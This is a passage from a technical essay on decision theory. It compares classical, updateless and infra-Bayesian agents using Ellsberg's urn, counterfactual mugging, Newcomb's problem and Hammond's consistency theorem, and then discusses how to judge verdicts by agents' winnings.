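The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein make a more damaging charge in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), which they published the following year as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. They argue that agents who avoid unknown probabilities behave absurdly over time.

The argument starts with an urn that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. It holds 120 balls: 40 black and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Ellsberg thought a rational person might prefer a $10 bet on black to one on red, and a $10 bet on "red or yellow" to one on "black or yellow". No single probability distribution allows both preferences, because the first requires black to be more likely than red and the second requires the opposite. Maximin, which ranks bets by their worst case, produces both. Black has a known chance of one third, while red might have no chance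 at all. "Red or yellow" has a known chance of two thirds, while the chance of "black or yellow" might be as low as one third.

Now suppose that the agent can first pay for an investment that returns $10 if the ball is yellow. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent gets a free $10 bet on either black or red. These are the worst-case expected values of each plan, before subtracting the cost of the investment:

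| | Plan to bet on black | Plan to bet on red |
|---|---|---|
| Did not invest | $3.33 | $0 |
| Invested | $3.33 | $6.67 |

The best plan is to bet on red after investing and on black otherwise. But by the time the agent places the bet, it knows that the ball is not yellow. The investment has failed, the money is gone whichever colour the agent picks, and the urn is unchanged, so an agent that follows the plan is letting a sunk cost decide its bet.

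It could avoid this by conditioning every distribution in its credal set on the announcement. The chance of black then lies between one third and one, and the chance of red between zero and two thirds, so the agent bets on black whether or not it invested. But an agent that has invested now breaks its plan, which lowers its guarantee from $6.67 to $3.33. If it foresees this, it will pay up to $3.33 not to hear the announcement. An agent with a single prior neither attends to sunk costs nor pays to avoid information, both of which most economists would consider irrational, according to Al-Najjar and Weinstein.

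Infra-Bayesians choose the consistent plan. Their update rule tracks what a policy earns on branches that the evidence has excluded, so the agent still bets on red after investing. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to this too, because they think only facts should change an agent's beliefs. This is in effect the classical theorists' complaint about paying Omega, that the agent lets a branch it knows to be unreal affect its choice. The urn case is harder to defend, though, because Omega's payment on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. At the urn, nobody predicts the agent's choice, and the investment pays the same on yellow whichever bet the agent would have made.

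However, the critics accept caution when somebody can rig the odds. They explain Ellsberg's preferences as a habit that works well against opponents but that people misapply to a harmless urn. This criticism applies to an agent that treats the weather the way Ingrid treats Omega, but not to Ingrid's refusal to bet, because Omega does rig Bob's betting game.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that nobody has shown that Ellsberg's preferences are rational responses to ambiguity. But he thinks that rational agents who lack good probabilities should aim for robust choices, and that these depend on context in ways that legitimately break the usual consistency conditions. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein conceded that Bayesian methods do not tell us what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them, which is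 essentially the infra-Bayesian complaint about priors.

### Repairing the update

It is possible to accept that complaint and keep a single prior, by changing how the agent learns. The statistician Peter Grünwald has developed a method that tempers each update with a learning rate η between zero and one:

new weight ∝ old weight × (probability of the data under the hypothesis)^η.

When η is one, this is ordinary conditioning. A smaller η makes the agent learn more slowly from the same data. Grünwald's method picks a value of η that would have predicted the data well. He and Thijs van Ommen tested it on simulated data that were noisier in some places than in others, using models that assumed equal noise everywhere. As the data accumulated, ordinary conditioning favoured increasingly complicated and worse models, and his method largely corrected this.

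Tempering helps little with the coin whose runs double in length, because it reduces the weight of all the flips equally, and the problem is that the old ones are no longer relevant. After 1,023 flips, the last 512 of them tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of tails at 66.6%. With η at 0.1, the estimate is 66.3%. Both agents will be wrong for a long time once the coin switches to heads.

An agent that gradually forgets does much better. Suppose each new flip reduces the weight of every earlier one by 10%. After a long run of heads, the agent gives heads a probability of about 92%, and when tails begin, it still favours heads for only seven flips, however long the run was. The drawback is that, unlike the classical agent's estimate, its estimate for an ordinary biased coin never converges.

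Each of these repairs works for one kind of error, and someone has to recognize which kind applies. Their advantage is that the repaired agents still make forecasts and accept favourable bets that a maximin agent might decline. But better learning rates would not help the causal version of Bob, who bets regardless of what he believes about how Omega selects its questions.

### Can a classical agent pay Omega?

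Schwarz thinks evolution could have produced people who refuse blackmail just by giving them some pride, without making them follow a new decision theory. A person who would rather suffer than give in to a blackmailer maximizes expected utility by refusing, and blackmailers who know this will leave that person alone. Similarly, two prisoners who care about each other's sentences will both stay silent.

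One could explain paying Omega in the same way. Suppose an agent gets satisfaction worth $150 from honouring this kind of bargain, even one it never made. It will pay the $100, but it will also pay $101 when Omega would have given only $100 on heads, a policy that loses money on average. And it will refuse to pay $200 even if the reward on heads would have been $1 million. To match the updateless choices, its satisfaction would have to vary with the reward and the odds, so its utility function would contain the updateless calculation.

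Another explanation is that the agent pays to keep a commitment to its past self. It could make one general commitment today, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to, and the classical theory recommends this if the agent expects to meet predictors. But Elga argues that an agent that cares only about money has no reason to avoid breaking a plan as such, and that a bare rule against breaking plans is about as plausible as one against breaking mirrors. If the agent dislikes breaking its word, we have described its utilities wrongly. If it has made itself unable to refuse, it has no choice for us to assess.

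That leaves a principle that rational agents keep commitments even when they could break them without penalty. Resolute choice theorists defend such a principle, but it isn't part of the classical theory. It would also have to cover commitments the agent never made, as in Nesov's problem. A principle that strong leads to the same choices as updateless decision theory, so adopting it changes the classical verdict.

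Updateless agents maximize expected utility in the ordinary way, only over policies, and the calculation that favours refusing after tails is ordinary expected utility too. Calling both classical therefore doesn't settle which one the agent should act on. MacAskill proposes to keep both, in a view he calls global causal decision theory. It evaluates acts, dispositions, rules and anything else separately, each by its own consequences. The best disposition before the toss is to pay, but the best act after tails is to refuse, and an agent who pays acts irrationally because of a disposition that was rational to have. This view is consistent and explains why paying seems attractive, but it keeps the classical verdict that paying after tails is irrational.

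The redescription of infra-Bayesianism starts from Newcomb's problem. An infra-Bayesian agent considers two environments, one for each prediction, without assigning them probabilities. If the agent's choice contradicts the prediction in some environment, the theory assigns that outcome infinite utility, which infra-Bayesians call Nirvana. Murphy, who picks the worst case for the agent, therefore always avoids that outcome.

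| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The infra-Bayesian agent takes one box. So does an evidential decision theorist who is certain that the prediction is correct, and both calculate a value of $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. This agreement alone does not show that infra-Bayesianism is evidential decision theory with more complicated mathematics.

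The infra-Bayesian agent and the evidential agent act differently in counterfactual mugging. If the infra-Bayesian agent's policy is to pay, Murphy can't choose the environment where Omega predicted a refusal, because the coin lands tails half the time and the agent would then reach Nirvana. The policy of paying is therefore worth $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth nothing, so the agent pays. The evidential agent refuses once it learns that the coin landed tails, even if it is certain that Omega never makes mistakes.

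An evidential theorist could get the infra-Bayesian answer by comparing whole policies before the toss and then keeping to the best one. But this means ignoring the observation that the coin landed tails, and evidential decision theory, as its defenders state it, conditions on such observations. The two theories could agree in Newcomb's problem because the agent there observes nothing about the prediction before it chooses, so choosing an act is equivalent to choosing a policy.

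## Which assumption each theory gives up, and when the old answer returns

An agent that follows a plan and an agent that conditions on each observation make the same choice in most decisions, because the best plan already prescribes whichever act will look best when the time comes. In the 1980s, economists and philosophers began to study what guarantees this, mainly to find out whether an agent could abandon expected utility and still stick to its own plans.

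### Hammond's argument

The economist Peter Hammond gave the best-known answer in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). He represents a decision as a tree that branches at each choice the agent makes, each chance event with known probabilities, and each point where the outcome depends on an uncertain state of the world. He requires the agent to behave in any part of a tree as it would if that part were the whole problem, and to choose based only on the available consequences, whatever the tree's shape. Hammond proved that such an agent maximizes expected utility if its behaviour varies continuously with the probabilities.

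His requirements combine dynamic consistency with separability. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) quotes the philosopher Edward McClennen's description of dynamic consistency as "consistency between planned choice and actual choice". *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) restates his definition more exactly: if we cut the plans that are best at the start down to what remains at some later point, we must get exactly the plans that are best at that point. Separability means that the right choice at a point depends only on what can still happen from there. Economists often call it consequentialism, which has little to do with the view of that name in ethics.

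A short argument shows why the two are so powerful together. Suppose that plans f and g pay the same amount, x, if some event E doesn't happen, but differ if it does.

1. By dynamic consistency, the agent prefers f to g at the start exactly when it will prefer f to g after learning that E has happened.
2. By separability, x can't affect that later preference, because the agent can no longer receive it.
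3. So x can't affect the preference at the start either, and the agent would rank the plans the same way if both paid some other amount.

Dynamic consistency and separability together imply the sure-thing principle, which Leonard Savage made a foundation of Bayesian decision theory. An agent that violates the principle therefore has to give up one of the two. The principle's counterpart for known probabilities is the independence axiom. If an agent prefers one prospect to another, it must keep that preference when we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with a third. With some further technical assumptions, these principles lead to expected utility.

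### Keeping the plan

Giving up dynamic consistency is risky because someone who knows how an agent will change its mind can offer it a series of trades that each look good at the time but leave it poorer. According to *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?*, McClennen questioned separability and plan reduction, two premises of the arguments that use such cases to defend expected utility. Plan reduction is the idea that an agent should value a plan only by the prospects it leads to.

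The economist Mark Machina also rejected separability. In his 1989 example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would be equally happy for either to get it, but she prefers to toss a coin. This preference already violates expected utility theory, under which a coin toss between two equally good outcomes can't be better than both. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then points out that his mother preferred a toss to simply giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If only the remaining possibilities matter, he is right, and she will have to keep tossing forever. Her sensible reply is that he has had his chance, and that chance still affects what she should do now even though it is gone.

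A defender of expected utility can say that Machina described the outcomes badly, because winning a treat in a fair toss is different from being given one. This preserves the theory only by including the history of the toss in the outcome.

In McClennen's proposal, resolute choice, the agent settles on a plan and later acts on it because it is the plan. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, interprets this as cooperation between the agent's successive selves and points out its main practical drawback, the amount of computation it can require. Separability lets an agent work backwards from the ends of a decision tree, solving each part once, but an agent who gives it up may have to compare whole plans. For 20 possible observations and two acts, that means comparing 1,048,576 plans instead of making 40 evaluations. Jaffray proposes versions of resolute choice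 that avoid the bad trades and remain practical to compute.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) replies to what it presents as the most compelling argument for separability, that agents who lack it sometimes end up badly off by their own standards. The argument can't show that an agent is behaving irrationally if the agent values a risky prospect for its own sake, and not just for the outcomes it may lead to. That seems right about Machina's mother, who values a fair toss.

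It doesn't help an updateless agent in counterfactual mugging. Such an agent values only money, and it violates separability because of how Omega decides what to pay.

### When the two ways of choosing agree

Let π be a policy, which assigns an act π(o) to every possible observation o. Its ex ante value is

V(π) = Σ P(o | π) × u(o, π),

where P(o | π) is the probability of observing o under the policy, and u(o, π) is the expected utility of the branch where the agent observes o. Suppose that the environment meets two conditions:

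- The policy does not affect the probabilities of the observations, so P(o | π) = P(o).
- The payoff on each branch depends only on the act the agent takes there, so u(o, π) = u(o, π(o)).

The value of the policy is then

V(π) = Σ P(o) × u(o, π(o)).

Each act now appears in only one term of the sum, so the agent can maximize each term separately. Multiplying by a positive P(o) doesn't change which act is best, and u(o, a) is the expected utility of act a after conditioning on o. The updateless and updateful agents therefore agree about which acts are best after every observation with positive probability.

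The walker with the umbrella meets both conditions, and could therefore find the best policy by considering each forecast separately.

In counterfactual mugging, heads and tails each have a probability of one half under any policy, so the condition on probabilities holds. But the payoff on heads depends on the agent's act on tails:

V(π) = ½ × u(heads, π(tails)) + ½ × u(tails, π(tails)).

The agent's act on tails appears in both terms. An agent that conditions on tails maximizes only the right-hand term, so it keeps its $100 and loses the $5,000 that paying would have added to the left-hand term.

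Schwarz's blackmail case violates the condition on probabilities instead. Once the threat arrives, the result depends only on whether the victim pays, but people who would refuse rarely receive such threats. MacAskill's bomb case is similar, because an agent that would take Right on seeing a bomb in Left will almost certainly see one, while an agent that would take Left anyway has a one in a trillion trillion chance of seeing one.

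Newcomb's problem has only one branch, so the conditions hold trivially and being updateless makes no difference.

In Hammond's trees, chance has fixed probabilities and each path ends in a fixed outcome. In counterfactual mugging, Omega's payment on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails, so Hammond's theorem doesn't cover the case, and an updateless agent can accept the theorem without contradiction. In any tree that the theorem does cover, an updateless agent with a single prior satisfies separability and chooses as the classical agent does.

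The conditions are sufficient for agreement but stricter than necessary. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability q. Paying on tails then changes the policy's value by

½ × (2q − 1) × $10,000 − ½ × $100.

At q = ½, Omega is only guessing, both conditions hold again, and paying is worth $50 less than refusing. Between 50% and the threshold of 50.5%, the branches are linked, but refusing is still the better policy. More generally, an updateless agent accepts a loss on one branch only if it brings a larger gain on the others, with each branch weighted by its probability. A slight dependence between branches usually does not change the classical verdict, so the theory explains why people who seldom meet good predictors would notice nothing wrong with conditioning.

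### The infra-Bayesian update rule

An infra-Bayesian agent does condition on what it observes, but it also records what its policy would have earned on the branches it has ruled out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write out the rule for problems with finitely many outcomes. They replace each probability distribution in the agent's set with a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a distribution over histories, λ is a weight, and b is a constant. A pair gives a payoff function f the value

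λ × E_μ[f] + b,

and the agent judges f by the lowest value that any pair gives it. In the simplest case, every pair starts with λ = 1 and b = 0.

Suppose the agent learns that an event L has happened, and let g be what its policy would have paid otherwise. Each pair then changes as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμ restricted to L, b + λ × E_μ[g outside L]).

The restriction removes the histories outside L without scaling up the ones that remain, so a distribution that made L unlikely now counts for less. The expected payoff from the removed histories goes into the constant. After the update, a pair therefore gives f the value

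λ × E_μ[f inside L] + λ × E_μ[g outside L] + b.

Before the observation, the pair assigned this same value to the complete policy of getting f if L happens and g if it doesn't. The lowest value over all the pairs is also unchanged, so the agent ranks its remaining options as it did when it made its plan, which is why the rule preserves dynamic consistency. The agent then rescales the results so that a payoff of 0 everywhere has the value 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere has the value 1, which doesn't change the ranking.

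When the set contains a single distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning. Write c for the value carried forward from the removed histories. Before rescaling, f has the value P(L) × E[f | L] + c, a constant payoff of 0 has the value c, and a constant payoff of 1 has the value P(L) + c. Subtracting c and dividing by P(L) leaves E[f | L], the Bayesian result. The removed histories make no difference because they add the same c to every option. With several distributions, c can vary between them, and this can change which distribution is the worst case. Aryal and colleagues call the agreement with Bayes' rule "an important sanity check" and confirmed it in simulations.

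### Red or black?

Ellsberg's urn shows how much the carried-forward value can matter. In the version that *On rereading Savage* (2021) describes, the urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, so red is the colour with a known chance. Ellsberg's preferences are to bet on red rather than black, but on black or yellow rather than red or yellow. This violates the sure-thing principle, because adding yellow to both bets should not reverse the preference. A Bayesian who considers every possible number of black balls equally likely expects 30 of them, gives red and black the same one-third chance, and has no preference in either pair of bets.

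Now suppose that someone draws a ball, announces that it isn't yellow, and lets the agent bet on red or black. A correct bet pays 1. The agent knew beforehand what it would receive if the ball was yellow, which was either 1 or 0. Its credal set contains every possible proportion of black and yellow, but it needs to check only the two extremes, an urn with no yellow balls and an urn with no black ones. In this table each sum shows the value of the bet plus the value carried forward from yellow, before rescaling:

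| Yellow would have paid | Bet | No yellow balls | No black balls | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1/3 + 0 | 1/3 + 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | Black | 2/3 + 0 | 0 + 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | Red | 1/3 + 0 | 1/3 + 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 | Black | 2/3 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 |

If yellow would have paid 1, the agent bets on black. Black and yellow balls together make up two thirds of the urn, and the agent would have won with either, so the plan is worth 2/3 whatever the mix of the two colors. If yellow would have paid 0, the value of betting on black depends on how many balls are black, so the agent bets on red.

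The more common approach is to condition each distribution separately and then apply maximin. Red then has a chance of at least 1/3, while black's chance may be zero, so the agent bets on red whatever yellow would have paid. The agent satisfies separability, but it breaks its plan if yellow would have paid 1, as did the agent that invested at Al-Najjar and Weinstein's urn.

Grove (2009), in *Updating Sets of Probabilities*, notes that conditioning each distribution in a set individually is the preferred updating method in the literature, but questions how well justified it is. Axioms that establish conditioning for a single distribution are nowhere near enough for a set, and the longer list needed for a set is less compelling.

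Other update rules fail on the urn problem in a different way. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) studies agents that discard the distributions that made the observation too unlikely and then condition the rest. Such an agent keeps a distribution only if the probability it gave the observation is at least ρ times the highest probability any distribution in the set gave it, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. If ρ is below one half, the agent bets on red in both versions of the problem. If ρ is above one half, it discards enough of the urns with few black balls to bet on black in both. Apart from a tie at exactly one half, no value of ρ makes the agent bet on black when yellow would have paid 1 and on red when yellow would have paid 0. To follow both plans, the agent has to take account of what yellow would have paid.

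Economists have known for some time that no update rule can preserve both separability and dynamic consistency for agents who are sensitive to ambiguity (*Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, 2019). Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff developed rules that keep dynamic consistency, as infra-Bayesians do.

Whether an infra-Bayesian agent is dynamically consistent depends on the definition. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) defines dynamic consistency in a way that implies separability, because each event gets one ranking of acts regardless of what the agent would have received if the event had not occurred. An infra-Bayesian agent does not meet this definition in the urn example. It is dynamically consistent in McClennen's sense, since it carries out the plan it made.

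Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found a way to keep both properties by restricting the credal set. They require it to be rectangular, which roughly means, as *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) explains, that one can build it by freely combining its probabilities for each observation with its probabilities after that observation. If payoffs also depend only on the act on each branch, a policy's value becomes

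V(π) = min over m of Σ m(o) × v(o, π(o)),

where m ranges over the possible probabilities of the observations, and v(o, a) is the worst-case value of act a after observing o. Raising the value of any branch can never lower V, so choosing the best act on each branch also gives a best plan. Separate conditioning and the infra-Bayesian rule can then follow the same plan.

But Ellsberg's urn doesn't have a rectangular set. The chance of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the chance of red after that announcement also ranges from 1/3 to 1. Making the set rectangular means allowing every combination of these values, including one that gives red an initial chance of only 1/9. An agent with this larger set would plan to bet on red in both versions and would stick to its plan, but it would be consistent only because it had discarded its knowledge that exactly a third of the balls are red.

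*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) explains the disagreement between update rules with a game against a bookie, where the agent's best choice depends on whether the bookie chooses a distribution before or after the observation. If the bookie has to fill the urn before the draw, the agent should follow the plan it made at the start. If the bookie can change the contents after announcing "not yellow", the agent should bet on red, since the bookie could then remove all the black balls. The contents of Ellsberg's urn don't change, which favours the infra-Bayesian rule over separate conditioning. This doesn't answer Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who would say that nobody filled the urn to make the agent lose.

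### Independence over policies

Updateless decision theory and infra-Bayesianism both keep dynamic consistency by giving up separability, but they differ over independence. An updateless agent ranks policies by expected utility, so it satisfies the independence axiom. If it prefers policy A's prospects to policy B's, it also prefers a fair coin toss between A's prospects and a third prospect C to a fair coin toss between B's prospects and C.

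Maximin breaks this rule. With Ellsberg's urn, a bet on red has a worst-case value of 1/3 and a bet on black has a worst-case value of 0. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets its chosen bet or a bet on yellow. Choosing red then has a worst-case value of ½ × 1/3 = 1/6, when there are no yellow balls. Choosing black is worth ½ × 2/3 = 1/3 for any mixture, because black and yellow balls always make up two thirds of the urn. Mixing both bets with yellow therefore reverses their order. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) notes that conflicts between the plan and the later choice can't arise in this way with a single distribution.

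| Agent and problem | Independence over policies | Keeps its plan | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, any tree of Hammond's kind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classical, Omega's coin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Updateless, Omega's coin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximin with separate conditioning, Ellsberg's urn | No | No | Yes |
| Infra-Bayesian, Ellsberg's urn | No | Yes | No |

Infra-Bayesianism departs further from the classical theory than updateless theories do. An updateless agent violates separability only when a predictor, or something else, links the branches, but an infra-Bayesian agent can violate it when betting on a ball from an ordinary urn. Hammond's theorem covers the urn case, so infra-Bayesians have to reject one of his requirements there, whereas updateless theorists can say that the theorem doesn't apply to their case.

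### Is recovery too easy?

A sceptic can object that it is easy to show that a new theory contains the old one. Any rule with a spare parameter can pass this test. For example, suppose someone proposes that agents should maximize expected utility plus k times the number of letters in the act's name. Setting k to zero recovers the classical theory exactly, but that is no reason to count letters.

The objection is largely right about the infra-Bayesian reduction to Bayes' rule. Separate conditioning also reduces to Bayes' rule when the set has only one member. So does the rule that discards unlikely distributions, for every value of ρ, because it compares the only distribution with itself and therefore keeps it. All these rules give the same answer in the classical case but different answers for Ellsberg's urn. Checking the reduction can therefore expose a mistake in the mathematics, but it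 isn't a way to choose between the rules when the set has more members.

The updateless result is harder to dismiss because its two conditions describe the environment and guarantee agreement with the classical theory for every prior, so nobody has to adjust the theory to get the classical answer. The theories can disagree only where at least one condition fails. An updateless agent will also refuse to pay, as the classical theory recommends, if its prior already includes the result of Omega's coin toss. This recovery doesn't count in the theory's favor, because it removes the disagreement by changing the agent's starting point.

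A recovery result is more informative when its condition explains why the old theory worked, and when someone can check that condition without already accepting the new theory. For example, relativity agrees closely with Newton's mechanics when bodies move slowly. This explains why Newton's mechanics worked for everyday objects, and anyone can measure whether an object is moving slowly without accepting relativity.

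### A restricted dominance principle

In decision theory, Boris Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* rejects the dominance principle behind the usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Under this principle, an agent should prefer an option that does better in every state of the world, as long as the agent's choice doesn't influence which state is actual.

Kment starts with a bet that Arif Ahmed devised. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that you won't raise your arm. You are certain that the past and the laws determine everything you do, and that you can influence neither.

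| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Don't raise it | +$1 | −$10 |

Raising your arm does better in both columns, so the dominance principle recommends it. But if you raise your arm, P is false and you lose $1, whereas if you don't, P is true and you win $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should keep your arm down.

Kment traces the failure to the dominance principle's assumption that, if your choice has no influence on the columns, each column has the same probability whichever option you are evaluating. Comparing the options column by column is safe only if the probabilities do stay the same. Kment argues that you should evaluate an option on the assumption that it is compatible with the facts you can't influence. The probability of P is then zero when you evaluate raising your arm and one when you evaluate keeping it down, even though you have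 no influence over P.

Kment's restricted principle adds a condition: the probability of each state must stay the same on the assumption that either option is possible. If you are certain that the facts beyond your influence leave both options open, the condition is met automatically and the old principle applies again, so you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If you are certain that those facts settle your choice, the restricted principle no longer supports taking both, and Kment's theory recommends taking one. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the expected value of taking one box is then $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. If you are unsure, you weigh the two evaluations by how likely you think each situation is.

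This recovery is sudden. Suppose you think there is an even chance that the million is in the box. As long as the past leaves some chance of either choice, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000, even if the past makes one choice 99.99% likely. The values jump only when you become certain that the past settles your choice. Kment replies that the relevant probabilities jump at the same point. That explains the jump, but it is still awkward to have to distinguish near-certainty from certainty before choosing a box. His starting example is also open to dispute, since James Joyce defends the causal verdict in a similar bet, arguing that an agent whose act is already settled isn't really facing a choice.

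Still, besides showing that his theory contains the old one, Kment finds a case outside the disputed problem where the old theory fails. He identifies the assumption that causes the failure and derives a restricted principle that keeps the old verdict wherever that assumption holds.

Updateless theorists can do much of the same. They reject the rule that an agent should choose the best act after conditioning, because they think it leaves out effects on other branches, but they can still use it wherever the two agreement conditions hold. They have more difficulty finding a case where their opponents would agree that the rule fails. Counterfactual mugging isn't such a case, because classical theorists think refusing to pay Omega is correct. The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma comes closer, but an agent can pay there and still refuse in counterfactual mugging.

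Infra-Bayesians can point to Bob's losses to Omega as a failure that Bob himself would recognize. Their restricted principle would be to average over a single prior only when its probabilities are trustworthy. This leaves a gap, because an agent usually can't tell whether its prior contains the truth, so it may not know when the principle applies.

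## How to score a verdict that the old theory rejects

Bob's losses to Omega count against him by his own standard, but few disputed cases can be scored this way. In Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, both sides agree about the payoffs but disagree about whether the richer agent chose better.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem much richer than two-boxers, and they like to ask them, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis replied for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about the million, because it wasn't there when they chose. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already concluded that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis preferred to say that irrationality is "pre-rewarded", since the money is in the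 box before anyone does anything irrational.

Lewis concluded that one-boxers need not agree that a predictor could reward whatever is truly irrational, though he had hoped they would. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave a million only for people he expects to choose irrationally by evidential standards. If taking one box is irrational, then taking it is a nearly certain sign of the million, which makes it rational by those standards. The same reasoning applies if taking both is irrational. If the two choices are tied, he never leaves a million, so taking both is better by $1,000 and they aren't tied. Such a predictor is therefore impossible. An evidential theorist can consistently deny that anyone could foreseeably get rich by being irrational, while a causal theorist can consistently say that this happens in Newcomb's problem. Lewis called this a standoff, and *Richness and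 rationality* also defends the view that the argument about riches doesn't settle the debate.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, corrects one part of the two-boxers' reply by pointing out that the predictor rewards people for being likely to take one box, whether or not that is irrational. The distinction matters because some tests are unfair. If a demon kills everyone who follows causal decision theory, their deaths don't show a defect in the theory, just as poisoning the patients who took a flu drug wouldn't make the drug worse than a placebo. Greene would exclude any problem whose rewards depend on which theory an agent follows rather than on what the agent would do. Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging meet this condition.

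Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, thinks that comparing agents' winnings is a fair test only if the agents had equal opportunities. In his case Bluecomb, an observer puts a million dollars in the closed box if the agent looks blue-eyed. Every month, Blue takes only the closed box and gets a million, while green-eyed Green takes both boxes and gets only the thousand in the open one. Blue is richer, but gives up $1,000 a month by leaving the open box. Wells argues that Newcomb's predictor could work similarly, by scanning brains for some property that one-boxers tend to have. One-boxers would then be rich because they had better opportunities, so we could not infer that they made better decisions.

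The comparison is less close than it looks. Blue would have had the million with any decision theory, because a person's decision theory doesn't affect their eye colour. In Newcomb's problem, if the scan detects how a person makes decisions, someone who became a one-boxer before the scan would find a million that they would otherwise have missed. If it detects a gene, the case is just like Bluecomb. Descriptions of Newcomb's problem usually don't specify what the scan detects.

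*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* makes a broader version of the two-boxers' complaint. It criticizes Yudkowsky's proposal to find out which agents leave with the most money and work out from them what is reasonable. For example, someone could reward you for sincerely believing the conclusion of a bad argument, and that wouldn't make the argument any better. That is right, but it shows only that the richest agents need not be the most rational. It leaves open whether they are when Omega asks for $100.

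### What the experiment varies

Greene suggests treating decision theory as an experimental science that uses thought experiments. An experimenter varies one thing, controls for the rest, and records what happens. If we vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, everyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than they would have got from taking one. If we instead vary the theory the agent follows, starting before the prediction, and let the predictor respond, agents whose theory recommends one box usually get a million dollars. Nobody disputes either result, but there is disagreement about which experiment measures rationality.

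Counterfactual mugging has the same structure. An agent's regret is the amount by which it falls short of some benchmark, and the two natural benchmarks give opposite scores:

| Benchmark | Regret of an agent who pays | Regret of an agent who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy, valued before the toss | $0 | $4,950 |
| Best act, valued after tails | $100 | $0 |

Each theory's agent does perfectly by that theory's own standard. If updateless theorists prove that their agent has the lowest possible regret relative to the best ex ante policy, they have proved only that an agent that maximizes a quantity maximizes it. The same is true of a classical theorist who measures regret after tails. Wells makes this objection to a common form of the argument about riches. The argument assumes that a choice is rational exactly when the people who make it have the highest average return, and that assumption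 is the evidential rule for choosing.

The ex ante benchmark also needs a starting date. Greene begins the experiment when the agent is first able to adopt a decision theory. If the predictor acted before the agent was born, nothing the agent adopts can affect the prediction, and Greene says we would be testing whatever produced the agent. The benchmark therefore covers a prediction made last week but not one made two hundred years ago, whereas an updateless agent would take one box in both cases. So someone who accepts judging whole policies can still reject many updateless verdicts, including the one about MacAskill's bomb if its long-dead predictor acted before the agent was born.

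Two-boxers have tried to find their own link between rationality and money. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the attempt as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe first proposes to equalize their opportunities. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, a two-boxer finds the million in one round out of ten. If both players faced those odds, taking one box would earn $100,000 on average and taking both would earn $101,000. But the predictor would then be wrong about one-boxers nine times in ten, so Chloe can't give Erica the same opportunities without changing the problem.

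Chloe eventually decides to ignore the money that people happen to find in front of them and count only what their choices add or waste. Erica replies with a game involving two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if a predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 90% of the time, so people who take X average $10 and people who take Y get $20. By Chloe's measure, taking X wastes only $10, because Y contains $10 more than X does on average. Taking Y wastes $70, because X would then contain $90 on average. She therefore has to take X, knowing that she will probably make less money. Her measure is consistent, but this is a serious drawback of using it to keep the two-box verdict.

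### A test with equal opportunities

The money an agent wins is better evidence when the prediction doesn't affect how much the agent can win. Wells designed such a test for evidential decision theory. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for nothing or pay $3,000 for it, and paying doesn't change what is inside.

A predictor then forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box, and sets a light. The light is on if there is a cheque and the predictor expects the agent to take the box for nothing. It is off if there is a bill and the predictor expects the agent to pay. In the two remaining cases, another coin toss decides. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

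If the predictor never makes mistakes, an evidential agent that has looked at the light will calculate these values:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

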